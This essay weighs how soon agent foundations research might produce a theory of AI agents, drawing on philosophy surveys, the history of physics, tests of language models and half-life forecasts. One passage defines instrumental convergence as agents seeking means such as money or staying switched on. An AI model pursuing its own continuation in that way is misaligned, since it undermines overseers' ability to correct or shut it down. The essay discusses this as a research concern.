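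The right threshold depends on what happens when an answer is slightly wrong. Newton's theory of gravity is only approximately correct, but engineers can use it to send a spacecraft to the Moon because they know roughly how large its errors are and can correct the course on the way. A slightly wrong theory of value may be harmless if people can notice the effects and change the AI. If they can't, Wei Dai's high standard makes sense.

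### Does safe AI need the answers?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then affiliated with MIRI, doubted that anyone had to solve these problems before building a powerful AI. People could try to build one that pursues what they would have wanted if they had thought for longer, or one that leaves them in control so they can make further choices later. Remaining in control does not require a formal definition of what that means. Christiano also argued that there are usually many ways to achieve a goal, so it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step.

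Wei Dai answered that every approach has hard problems, even if no single problem comes up in all of them. For example, an AI will inevitably influence which options people have and what they choose, so it isn't obvious what remaining in control would mean. Christiano expected the important questions to be empirical ones that are merely hard to test. Wei Dai pointed out that finding a program's security holes is also an empirical problem, and people have a poor record of solving it. He also expected careful developers to lose ground to people who think their values are simple or who don't plan far ahead, because those people won't wait for the safety work.

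Christiano has the stronger argument about whether philosophical problems must be solved first. Wei Dai could not name one that everyone must solve first, and a few examples of hard problems don't show that every approach will fail. But Christiano's proposal mostly postpones the philosophy, so it depends on people having time and still being able to change course.

In 2019 Wei Dai restated the worry as an argument from philosophical difficulty. A good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions, and Wei Dai saw only a few ways to get them, each with its own risks. People could find the answers in advance. They could build AI that reasons well about philosophy, either by understanding such reasoning themselves or by having the AI learn it from them. They could stop developing technology at some point and think for thousands or millions of years. Or they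 could build AI that stays correctable, so that the users who care about philosophy have time to work on it.

When asked whether rough answers might be enough for a fairly good future, even if the best possible future needs exact ones, Wei Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky this way but did not want to rely on it. Wei Dai also thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years. A century and a million years are both far longer than MIRI thought it had, so the difference hardly matters for a forecast about agent foundations.

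### How much do philosophers converge?

The claim that philosophers solve almost nothing has so far rested on general impressions, but Chalmers tried to make it precise. He accepts that philosophers make progress, and asks why they don't make more. His thesis is that philosophers as a group have not come much closer to agreeing on true answers to the big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body, whether people have free will and what the basic principles of morality are. By "much closer" he means that agreement has increased as much as it has in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

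Chalmers measures convergence on questions that were big at the start of the period, so that questions answered since then still count. The ideal evidence would be surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909 on what the big questions were and how to answer them. No such surveys exist, so Chalmers relies on more recent data and on a comparison of two famous lists.

Hilbert published 23 mathematical problems in 1900. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert looked for problems he thought mathematicians could solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to the classic puzzles. Mathematicians also disagree, even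 now, about whether Gödel and Gentzen settled the consistency of arithmetic, one of Hilbert's more philosophical problems.

The 2009 survey had 30 questions, and 931 philosophers responded. On 23 of the questions, no answer reached 60% support. The only view with more than 80% support was that the external world exists and that we can know about it.

Bourget and Chalmers repeated the questions in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* and added 70 new ones. The table gives the most popular answers to five of the big questions, as percentages of everyone who completed each survey.

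| Question | Most popular answer | 2009 (931 people) | 2020 (1,785 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 82% | 79% |
| God | Atheism | 73% | 66% |
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59% | 58% |
| Mind | Physicalism (the mind is physical) | 57% | 50% |
| Ethics | Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56% | 60% |

Only moral realism gained support, by just four points. Some of the changes probably reflect who answered, because the 2020 survey went to a much wider group, 23% of whom completed it. Results from comparable departments are available for Newcomb's problem, and they show that the balance of opinion hardly changed.

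The eleven years between the surveys are too short to tell slow convergence from none. Chalmers thinks that, on an optimistic reading, the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 may have risen by 10 to 20 percentage points in two centuries. At that rate, the share would rise by about one point between the surveys, which is too little for them to detect. Even at the top of that range, an answer that 60% of philosophers accept today would take three hundred years to reach 90%.

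*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that professional philosophers publish far more than they used to but still have not converged on the big questions. This may be partly because many of them spend years on narrow questions, so more papers need not mean more effort on the big ones. Still, most philosophers in the 2020 survey said their field had made progress, with 42% saying a lot and 47% a little, while 4% said none.

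### Why arguments seldom settle things

Chalmers begins his explanation with the premises of philosophical arguments. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, and experimenters from observations that others can repeat. But a philosopher arguing for a surprising conclusion nearly always needs at least one premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. Allais, for example, rejected Savage's axiom. The opponents then work out what else they have to believe, and both sides end up with more sophisticated versions of their old views.

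Formal methods help less than one might hope, because a theorem needs a further premise to connect it to the philosophical question. To conclude from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, we must also assume that a rational agent obeys their axioms, and people dispute that assumption.

Chalmers thinks philosophers do better at showing that a view is wrong. His example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so it happens to show the right time when someone looks at it. They have a justified, true belief about the time, but it seems wrong to say they know it. Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963, and Chalmers treats the theory's defeat as a clear case of convergence. But in the 2020 survey, 21% of the roughly 1,100 philosophers who were asked about the theory still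 accepted it or leaned toward it. If that is one of philosophy's best results, philosophy's standard of agreement is well below that of mathematics.

### Do solved problems leave philosophy?

A commenter on Wei Dai's post gave the standard reply to this. Many questions that once counted as philosophy now count as science because somebody found out how to answer them. Newton and Galileo thought of themselves as philosophers. If every problem leaves philosophy once it is solved, philosophers will appear to have solved nothing, even if they have solved many problems.

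Wei Dai accepted that some problems had left philosophy, but thought they were the easier ones, where people could check a proposed solution with a proof or an experiment. The problems in designing a safe AI did not seem to be like that. The commenter replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy. For example, cognitive science would have been much harder if the brain had been only a conduit for the soul.

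Chalmers calls the splitting off of new sciences from philosophy "disciplinary speciation" and thinks it explains part of philosophy's record. But the new sciences have often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. He also thinks the questions these sciences answered were only a small fraction of the big questions of 1809 or 1909. Even if solved problems always leave philosophy, we still need to know why these particular problems have stayed.

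Three subjects close to agent foundations allow a better test, because each began at least partly in philosophy and now has a mathematical theory.

Logic took the longest, from Aristotle's classification of valid arguments in the fourth century BC to Frege's publication of the first modern system in 1879. Logicians now agree completely about which arguments are valid in first-order logic, but not about whether it is the correct logic for reasoning in general. In the 2020 survey, 54% of respondents favored classical logic, the standard kind, and 26% favored some alternative.

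Probability split in a similar way. Kolmogorov's axioms settled how to calculate with probabilities, but people still dispute what a probability is and sometimes what its value should be. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first awakening. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say one half, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. Others say one third, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Most respondents to the survey didn't choose either answer, and those who did split about 60 to 40 in favor of one third.

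Turing settled what a person can calculate by following rules, but not whether following rules is enough for understanding. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. In a 2020 survey, 60% of the philosophers asked about this case thought there was no understanding in the room, and 16% thought there was.

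In all three subjects, people split off a question that had an agreed test and answered it, while the rest of the problem stayed in philosophy. This supports Wei Dai's view that the solved problems were the ones with checkable answers. But the test did not always exist at the start. Nobody in 1930 knew how to check a definition of "procedure". Turing's analysis of what a clerk can do was a philosophical argument, and it convinced even Gödel. It is a good example of what Wei Dai had asked for, a case where philosophical progress was important for the science that followed.

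### How much of the pessimism remains?

The reply removes the most extreme pessimism. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that philosophers had 20 big questions in 1809, and that four became sciences and got answers while one was answered within philosophy. Someone who looks only at the 16 questions that stayed in philosophy will find a success rate of about 6% in two centuries. The true rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, which is four times as high, but three quarters of the questions still went unanswered for two hundred years.

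A forecaster can make better predictions by knowing which questions have an agreed test. In this example, all four questions that acquired a test got answers, compared with one of the other 16. For a problem in agent foundations that nobody yet knows how to check, the forecast depends mostly on how likely someone is to find a test. The history of philosophy has few examples of people finding one quickly, including Turing's.

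Some philosophers think people are not intelligent enough to answer the remaining philosophical questions. Peter van Inwagen argues that our lack of progress shows we are not far above the level of intelligence needed, and that being only just above it would be a strange coincidence, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that we seem to be only just clever enough to answer a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so the coincidence has already happened there. He leaves open whether philosophy falls within the same range, and recommends working on the assumption that it does.

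## Can the theory be found without experiments?

Scientists can settle many disputes that philosophers can't, because they can make observations that both sides accept. If researchers could test a theory of agents this way, agent foundations might belong with physics or biology, and a forecaster could use the track record of those sciences instead of philosophy's. Altair, who compared the field to computer science, doubts that experiments would help at this stage.

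### Altair's argument

Altair spends the working day reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to do. Altair compares this to asking why nobody has soldered together a prototype.

Part of the reason is that the powerful agents Altair worries about don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. In August 2025 Altair wrote that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon in question. Altair also thinks that researchers lack understanding rather than data. Chemists needed experiments because many different laws of matter would fit everyday experience, but Altair thinks that decades of living among agents, combined with intensive discussion with other researchers, provide enough information to work out the theory of agents. If so, the answers follow from what people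 already know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. Our ignorance about agents would then be a kind of logical uncertainty, and thinking would be the right way to reduce it.

Altair adds that AI reverses the usual order of science. Physicists observe something and look for the law behind it, whereas people studying AI already know the laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) and want to predict what will happen. For example, they want to predict how many AI systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money or staying switched on.

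### Cosmology and the atomic bomb

Altair gives two precedents. Cosmologists developed a deep and precise theory of the origin of the universe without being able to experiment on it, and nuclear physicists got the first reactions and explosions mostly right.

Cosmologists managed without such experiments, but they needed new observations. In 1917 Einstein applied general relativity, his theory of gravity, to the universe as a whole. His equations did not allow a universe full of matter to stay the same size, but he assumed that ours did, so he added a term to keep its size constant. He gave up the static universe only after Edwin Hubble reported in 1929 that more distant galaxies are moving away faster. Some astronomers still believed that the universe had no beginning, and most of them dropped this belief only after 1965, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint microwave radiation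 left over from a hot early universe.

Einstein could have predicted the expansion of the universe by trusting his original equations, so the episode partly supports Altair. But Einstein didn't think he was short of data in 1917 either, so a researcher's feeling that observations wouldn't help is weak evidence that they wouldn't.

The nuclear physicists depended on experiments at almost every step. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made new, heavier elements. Four years later Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, among the products, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realized that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Before Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942, they built smaller piles of uranium and graphite to measure how neutrons multiplied. In 1944 the bomb's designers gave up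 their first plutonium design because measurements showed that plutonium made in reactors splits spontaneously too often. Their new design worked on the first try in July 1945, after more than a decade of smaller experiments.

Even then, the theory had dangerous gaps. In 1954 American physicists expected a new type of hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This is a discouraging precedent for hopes of getting a dangerous technology right on the first try.

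### What could researchers test now?

The nuclear physicists could study the reaction on a scale too small to hurt them. The anonymous critic of Altair's essay thought researchers in agent foundations could do something similar, because humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like and the models are very cheap to experiment on. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. Soares has written that the first minds people build will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate component that holds the goal. Such a mind may be no closer to an ideal agent than a person is.

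The critic also said that people behave like agents with consistent goals in some ways and not in others. Researchers lack data on exactly where this description stops being accurate, for people or for AI models, and the critic thought this might be the most important question for the field to answer.

Altair replied that "experiments" had meant only things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions behind a conjecture are realistic, and plans to apply a theory once it makes strong claims. After a little more than three years of work, there was no such theory to check yet, and Altair would not have been surprised if finding one took a few more years.

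The critic has the stronger argument about experiments. It's reasonable to develop a theory before testing it, but Altair also wrote that researchers are not yet sure which mathematical objects describe agents. A surprising observation is especially valuable at that stage, because it can rule out a definition before anyone spends years proving theorems about it. Turing managed without experiments, but everyone already agreed about what a clerk does, whereas people disagree about whether a given language model has goals at all.

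### How much did Einstein already know?

Yudkowsky tells the story that Einstein would have pitied the good Lord if astronomers had contradicted general relativity. To explain this confidence, Yudkowsky says he thinks Einstein must already have had most of the evidence he needed, or he would never have picked out the right equations. Suppose there are a million equally plausible theories. Evidence worth 20 yes-or-no questions raises the right one from a chance of one in a million to about even odds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Another 7 questions' worth raises it above 99%. Finding the right theory therefore takes far more evidence than confirming it. Bagiński cited this argument in support of Altair, since it suggests that a theorist can already have enough data.

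Einstein's evidence, however, included very precise measurements. Loránd Eötvös had shown that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in twenty million. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and they put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of his theory predicted an excess of 18 arcseconds. The final version, in November 1915, predicted 43. His theory had therefore passed a hard test four years before astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight.

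Einstein's confidence was also a poor guide. In March 1914 he told Besso that he no longer doubted his theory, whatever the August eclipse might show. This earlier version of the theory predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. The eclipse measurement would have contradicted him, but the First World War broke out before anyone could make it.

Agent foundations has no measurement to test its theories against, as general relativity had in the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession that Newtonian gravity couldn't explain. Psychologists have measured people violating expected utility theory, but even those results don't refute its axioms, which describe how a rational agent would choose.

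### The comparison to string theory

In the thread under Altair's essay, commenter Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Physicists usually assume the strings are about 10⁻³⁵ meters long. The most powerful collider can't study distances smaller than about 10⁻¹⁹ meters, which is ten million billion times the length of a string.

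Showell borrowed the argument from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has criticized string theorists for choosing a subject that nobody can test. In Showell's view, agent foundations researchers do the same by studying idealized superintelligent systems. They use humans and existing AI only as examples to fit their models to, without making testable predictions about them. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect to run experiments eventually.

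Altair called this a misconception, because the field aims for a theory of agency in general that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell answered that idealized superintelligence was the field's method rather than its goal, and asked to see the predictions. Altair said that most of the work by Garrabrant, Demski and several others does not use that method, but offered no prediction.

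Other commenters disagreed about whether string theory deserves its reputation. One called it a leading theory because it can account for everything physicists observe. Another had the impression that there are countless versions, all consistent with the observations, and no way to tell which is right. Mitchell Porter replied that many versions contain the known particles, but usually along with others that nobody has seen. The real test is whether a version gives the right masses and forces. These are hard to calculate, but physicists are getting better at it.

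The comparison with string theory is unfair to agent foundations in one respect, because string theorists would need an impossibly large collider, whereas anyone can study people or language models. But Altair weakened this defense by writing that experiments on existing models would not be useful. A general theory of agency should cover weak agents too, so if it makes predictions about current systems, experiments on those systems should be able to count against it. It also becomes harder to argue that AI models don't show agency as they get better at pursuing goals on their own.

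### Systems that have to be simulated

John Conway's Game of Life illustrates what Bagiński's comparison to complex systems could mean. It has a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three live neighbors becomes or stays alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and every other cell dies or stays dead. People have built working Turing machines out of these cells, so by an argument like Turing's, no general method can predict whether a given pattern will eventually die out. Someone who knows all the rules may still have to run a pattern to find out what happens to it.

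People can know how a network learns without knowing what it will do after training, and there may be no quick way to work that out. This is a problem for Altair's point that people already know the laws behind AI.

However, people can prove useful things about the Game of Life. For example, no pattern, even one that nobody has simulated, can spread faster than one cell per step, because each cell responds only to its immediate neighbors. A theory of agents might similarly leave most of an AI's behavior to experiment but let people prove that it will never do certain things, which matters most for safety. Bagiński thought nobody could know in advance what form the theory would take.

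### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

People in AI safety had argued about a broader version of this question for years. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, and people still don't agree on what the dispute is about.

Ngo's essay compared intelligence to momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a simple formula, mass times velocity. Fitness is as important in biology as momentum is in physics, but no biologist can calculate it from a simple equation, because it depends on almost everything about an animal and its surroundings. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum, and so finds it natural to believe in an ideal decision theory or a simple general theory of intelligence. Ngo was skeptical, because the intelligence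 of humans, animals and neural networks is messy. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe most things, but less so about intelligent thought.

Kosoy replied that fitness does have an exact definition, based on an organism's expected number of descendants, and that biologists use mathematical models of it. She argued that the complexity of brains does not rule out a simple theory of what they do. She also pointed out that theories tend to get messier from physics to biology to economics, because each subject depends on more details of the world. She expected rationality to be at the simple end, because it consists of the rules people use to build theories, including physics. Ngo answered that mathematics is much more complicated than tic-tac-toe, even though people can use it to analyze the game.

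Another commenter noted that better algorithms are often more complicated. The school method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and the faster methods are harder to describe. A theory of the most capable agents might likewise be more complicated than a theory of simple ones.

The best reply to Ngo was an analogy with birds. A full explanation of how a bird works is extremely complex, but engineers didn't need one to build machines that fly faster than any bird. They needed a theory of flight. Similarly, if people can choose how to build an AI, they may only need a theory of the kind of agent they decide to build. But this works only if they build that kind of agent, and training produces neural networks without anyone designing the details.

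Demski, who was then working on agent foundations at MIRI, said that giving up realism about rationality would not much change his view of the research. He agreed that people could learn more about ideal agents, and partly agreed that this would help them build AI they understood better. But he did not expect this to happen in time to affect real systems. He came closest to endorsing the view that an alternative was worth trying even if it was unlikely to work, because the usual ways of building AI were so unlikely to be safe.

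### Why Ngo changed his mind

Ngo once doubted that happiness or start-ups follow simple laws the way planets do. In October 2025 he wrote that his position was now close to the realism he had criticized. When someone asked him to explain, he pointed to two pieces of writing.

In his 2024 essay *Defining alignment research*, Ngo describes alignment as a problem for fundamental science, where discoveries often turn out to be simple and to apply far beyond the original question. Physicists studying the heavens found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life. Ngo therefore expects breakthroughs in alignment to look like new theories of physics, with precise and powerful predictions.

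He also compares machine learning to psychology in the 1950s. Behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner described how rewards shape behavior and refused to discuss what happens in the mind. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that their approach could not explain how people handle so many sentences they have never heard. Ngo thinks that once an AI behaves consistently across many different tasks, people will find it hard to predict without a theory of its thinking. But he expects much of that theory to come from studying the insides of neural networks, which is a form of observation.

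In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo argues that AI safety researchers' concepts have turned out to describe language models better than the concepts of mainstream machine learning do. In the older machine-learning view, people gave an AI a goal by writing a reward function, so telling it what to do in English hardly made sense. That view also left no room for situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

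This is evidence that people can learn something about future AI by thinking ahead. It is weaker evidence that they can find a mathematical theory that way, because these concepts are mostly informal. Ngo praises MIRI's former agent foundations team, but he thinks a MIRI paper that formalized instrumental convergence was not very useful. He also picked these examples because they succeeded.

Ngo and Altair still view evidence very differently. In 2026 Ngo wrote that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that the same principles apply to agents of every size, from the parts of a mind to a whole country. If so, economics, sociology and politics provide evidence for a theory of AI. He has come to expect simple laws, as in physics, but he still wants to use data to find them.

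His own research plan could produce a test. He wants to describe mathematically how agents are made up of smaller agents and then look for these parts inside neural networks. As an illustration, he suggests that an AI's largest parts might predict 80% of the variation in its choices and the next largest 80% of the remainder, for a total of 96%. A commenter expected current networks to be too messy to have such parts.

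### Do language models behave like Solomonoff's predictor?

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, answered the complaint about testable predictions with an example. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without special training, at the task Solomonoff's theory describes, and had tested the prediction.

The test builds on *Learning Universal Predictors*, by Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They generated sequences by running random programs and trained neural networks to predict what came next. Short programs come up more often by chance, so simple patterns are more common in the data, much as in Solomonoff's model. The networks also did well on some easier kinds of sequence they had not been trained on.

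Wyeth asked the reverse question, whether a network trained on ordinary text could predict the output of random programs. He tested several sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones. At each step, the model gave a probability for the next digit and received a penalty based on the probability it had given the correct one. The penalty was about 0.11 for a probability of 90% and about 0.69 for 50%, so a lower total is better. For comparison, Wyeth trained one network on random programs, though for only 52,000 steps instead of DeepMind's 500,000. He also fitted simple statistical models that predict each digit from the few before it.

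The specially trained network did best, but not by much. GPT-2 easily beat the simple statistical models, even though those models had trained on 10,000 other sequences of the same kind. The larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than the smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. Wyeth also mentioned, but had not yet looked into, a finding by Peter Bloem that training a network on a similar task first makes it better at predicting text.

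This is a test because the prediction could have failed, but explanations other than Solomonoff's theory could also fit the result. One commenter pointed out that any system able to express a wide range of patterns might do well, even if it searched for them by guessing at random. Wyeth, who had spent a week on the project, also concluded that the models might be doing something else that happens to work.

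Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, went further and argued mathematically that both the training and the predictions of language models approximate Solomonoff's method. They used the theory to decide which worked examples to show a model before asking it to classify a text. Examples that the model classified with low confidence helped more than those it classified with high confidence, especially when the model was small. But machine learning researchers have used a similar rule to choose training examples since the 1990s, without Solomonoff's theory, so this result is only modest support for the theory. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's method.

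A less ambitious claim is that language models prefer simple explanations. *In-Context Learning and Occam’s Razor* links this preference to how they learn from examples in a prompt. The preference is consistent with Solomonoff's theory, but also with any other theory that treats simpler hypotheses as more likely.

All these tests concern prediction, which is the oldest and least disputed part of a theory of agents. Solomonoff's predictor never chooses anything, so even if it matched language models perfectly, we would learn nothing about how an agent should deal with a predictor, trust a successor or accept correction. To test a theory of those things, researchers would have to derive a surprising prediction about what an AI will choose and then check it. Achieving Ngo's 80% would be a good start.

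## How much does the forecast change with the reference class?

Forecasting from a comparison with another field requires an estimate of how quickly people solve problems in that field. A convenient measure is the half-life, the time people take to solve half the problems in a class. Famous mathematical conjectures are the best place to start because they have the closest thing to a statistical record.

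### A half-life for famous conjectures

In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. The group updated the list in 2020. Bergal used it in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* to estimate how long such conjectures stay open.

Averaging the solution times of solved conjectures leaves out the open ones, which tend to be slow. The Kaplan–Meier method includes them by counting each open conjecture for as long as it has been observed. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

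Suppose a list has four conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 40, while the other two are still open after 20 and 60 years. One of the four was solved at age 10, so three quarters survived. Only two of the remaining three reached age 40, because the third is only 20 years old. One of those two was solved at that age, so half survived. The estimated share of conjectures that stay open for more than 40 years is therefore ¾ × ½, or 37.5%. Averaging the times for the two solved conjectures would have given 25 years and ignored the two that are still open.

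Bergal found that the results for the real list fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On this curve, the share of conjectures still open after *t* years is

2^(−*t*/117).

A new conjecture has about a 6% chance of being solved within a decade and about a 45% chance within a century. An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture's age makes no difference, so one that has been open for two hundred years has the same 6% chance of being solved in the next ten as one proposed today.

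That last implication is suspicious because some conjectures are surely much harder than others, and if the easy ones are solved first, the rate of solutions should drop as a group of conjectures ages. One of the biases Bergal lists may explain why the curve doesn't show this drop. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would leave out old unsolved ones and make the half-life look too short. Another bias would make the half-life too long for ordinary conjectures, because a conjecture may become famous for being hard. Bergal also suspects that people remember very recent solutions especially well, and warns that the later part of the curve rests on few cases. The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the estimate there is zero, which the spreadsheet function could not handle.

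### Stating the problem comes first

Bergal suggests that the figures may help to forecast theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those resemble problems in mathematics. The resemblance is weak in one important way, because the problem of finding a theory of agents is not well-posed from the start, as a conjecture is. The 117 years are measured from when someone writes down an exact statement, and most of the time it took to develop theories of computability and probability had passed before anyone could do that.

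Suppose that people have to state the problem exactly before they can start to solve it, and that each stage has a half-life of 117 years. The chance that they finish both stages within a century is about 12%, compared with 45% for a conjecture, which needs only the second stage. Within ten years, the chances are about 0.2% and 6%. The half-life for the first stage is made up, since nobody has collected data on it, but any long first stage has a similar effect.

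A theory also consists of more than one result. If a theory of agents required solving four conjectures, each with a 45% chance of being solved within a century, the chance of solving all four in that time would be about 4% if they were independent, which they probably aren't. Kosoy expects a single theory to clear up several puzzles together, and if she is right, the chance could be close to 45%.

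### What ten years without a theory can show

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can give each one some weight, then adjust the weights based on the field's own record. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on three classes. Problems in the fast class have a half-life of 10 years, roughly like the questions that mathematicians settle soon after stating them. The half-life is 117 years in the middle class, which is AI Impacts's figure, and 1,000 years in the slow class, which a pessimist might guess for the big questions of philosophy.

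The field then goes ten years without a finished theory, as agent foundations did between the 2014 agenda and the team's departure from MIRI. Bayes's rule multiplies each weight by the chance of this outcome under its class, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Half-life | Starting weight | Chance of no solution in 10 years | New weight | Chance of a solution in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
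| 10 years | 33% | 50% | 21% | 75% |
| 117 years | 33% | 94% | 39% | 11% |
| 1,000 years | 33% | 99% | 41% | 1.4% |

A forecaster who was sure of the class would put the chance of a solution in the next 20 years at 75%, 11% or 1.4%, depending on the class. The highest forecast is more than fifty times the lowest. A forecaster who uses all three classes with the new weights gets about 20%. Three quarters of that comes from the fast class, although it now has the smallest weight. Before the ten years of failure, the same forecaster would have put the chance of success over 20 years at 29%.

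Ten years of failure count moderately against the fast class but barely separate the other two. That outcome had a probability of 94% under the middle class and 99% under the slow one, so it shifts the odds between them by only about 5%. It would take more than 130 years of failure to double the odds of the slow class over the middle one, whereas 11 years are enough to double the odds of the middle class over the fast one. Someone who already thought that agent foundations was like philosophy or a famous conjecture has learned almost nothing since 2014.

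The forecast therefore depends mainly on how plausible the forecaster found the fast class at the start. If the forecaster had given it 10% and split the rest equally among the other classes, the chance of a solution in the next 20 years would now be about 10%. If the forecaster had given it 60%, the chance would be about 36%. Arguments about whether agent foundations resembles the theories on Kosoy's list affect the result more than the evidence from the field's first ten years does.

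Another twenty years would be more informative. After thirty years without a theory, the weights, which started equal, would be about 6%, 43% and 50%, and the chance of success in the following twenty years would be about 10%.

### Counting work instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure because they don't account for how many people worked on a problem. If ten people work on one problem and a thousand on another, ten years of failure is much stronger evidence about the second.

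Agent foundations has been a very small field, since even alignment as a whole may have had only ten to twenty original thinkers. If an average of ten to thirty people worked on agent foundations full-time over the ten years, they put in 100 to 300 researcher-years. This is a rough guess, but a figure ten times higher would be hard to defend.

People in the field disagreed about this in early 2025 when they discussed *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay in which the writer Ben Landau-Taylor attacked the political strategy of people who fear AI. Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, posted the essay there. In the discussion, someone remarked that most people who want to slow AI down hope to gain time for technical research. Pace replied that he had become pessimistic about the technical problems even with 100 years to work on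 them.

Asked why, Pace gave two reasons. He thought agent foundations had made progress, but he did not think the best work of the previous ten years was clearly 10% of what was needed. He also said that when the number of people working on alignment grew about a hundredfold, most of the newcomers avoided the real problem and worked on what was easier to study. He guessed that he would have "maybe a 25% chance of success" in 100 years if he could build up a field slowly and set much of its culture.

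On an exponential curve, a 25% chance in 100 years means a half-life of about 240 years, roughly twice that of the famous conjectures, and a chance of about 3% in any ten years. Pace's forecast therefore depends on his judgment of how much of the work is done, and hardly at all on the lack of a finished theory so far. He himself doubted that it made sense to count progress in equal steps. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that alignment as a whole might be 10% done, mostly because of progress in the last five years or so. At that rate, the other 90% would take another 45 years. People who follow the research closely can disagree about whether it has reached 10%, and nobody has a way to check.

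Another commenter in the 2025 thread was much more hopeful than Pace and would have felt good about the progress if alignment had been a normal science with no deadline. The commenter listed several advances, including a better understanding of what kinds of algorithm neural networks learn and of how a mind too small to run Solomonoff's method can still extrapolate from old data to new, a problem the commenter considered largely solved. The commenter thought all the money spent on alignment and AI governance in twenty years came to less than one year's budget at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which is about €1.2 billion. With a hundred years, the commenter would have been "mostly" optimistic, even if people had to get the first superintelligent machine right on the first try, but thought there was too little time.

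Part of this disagreement is about which work to count. Pace's first reason was about agent foundations, while many of the hopeful commenter's examples came from studies of actual neural networks. Someone who thinks the theory will come from such studies, as Ngo does, can point to more progress than someone who counts only theorems about ideal agents.

David Manheim, who also works on AI risk, objected that Pace was drawing conclusions from a tiny effort. He argued that progress on deep technical problems usually comes from geniuses who appear only a few times in a generation, from large groups of researchers, or from both, while agent foundations had a handful of very able people. He thought humanity had not yet made even a "semi-serious attempt", because matching fields that have made significant progress in a decade would take another dozen people of Scott Garrabrant's caliber at each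 of a dozen universities. Even fields of that size, he added, sometimes fail.

In a further reply, a commenter who counted themselves among the agent foundations researchers agreed with most of this but doubted that any group of people now alive could solve the problem. The commenter thought it might take many hundreds of geniuses, a number they admitted was made up, because understanding minds in depth is "harder than anything humanity has done so far by a lot". They called Garrabrant's best-known result, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, a work of genius but thought it no more useful for alignment than "random philosophy". Manheim disagreed, and thought it solved part of a problem that people had originally considered critical.

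Manheim's comparison uses a field with a dozen people at each of a dozen universities, or 144 researchers. Agent foundations has received 100 to 300 researcher-years of work, so its first decade amounts to between eight months and two years of work by a field of that size. If the three half-lives in the illustration describe a field with 144 researchers, and the decade counts as one year, the weights move from 33% each to 32%, 34% and 34%. The forecaster has learned practically nothing, so Manheim is right that the record so far is no reason for despair.

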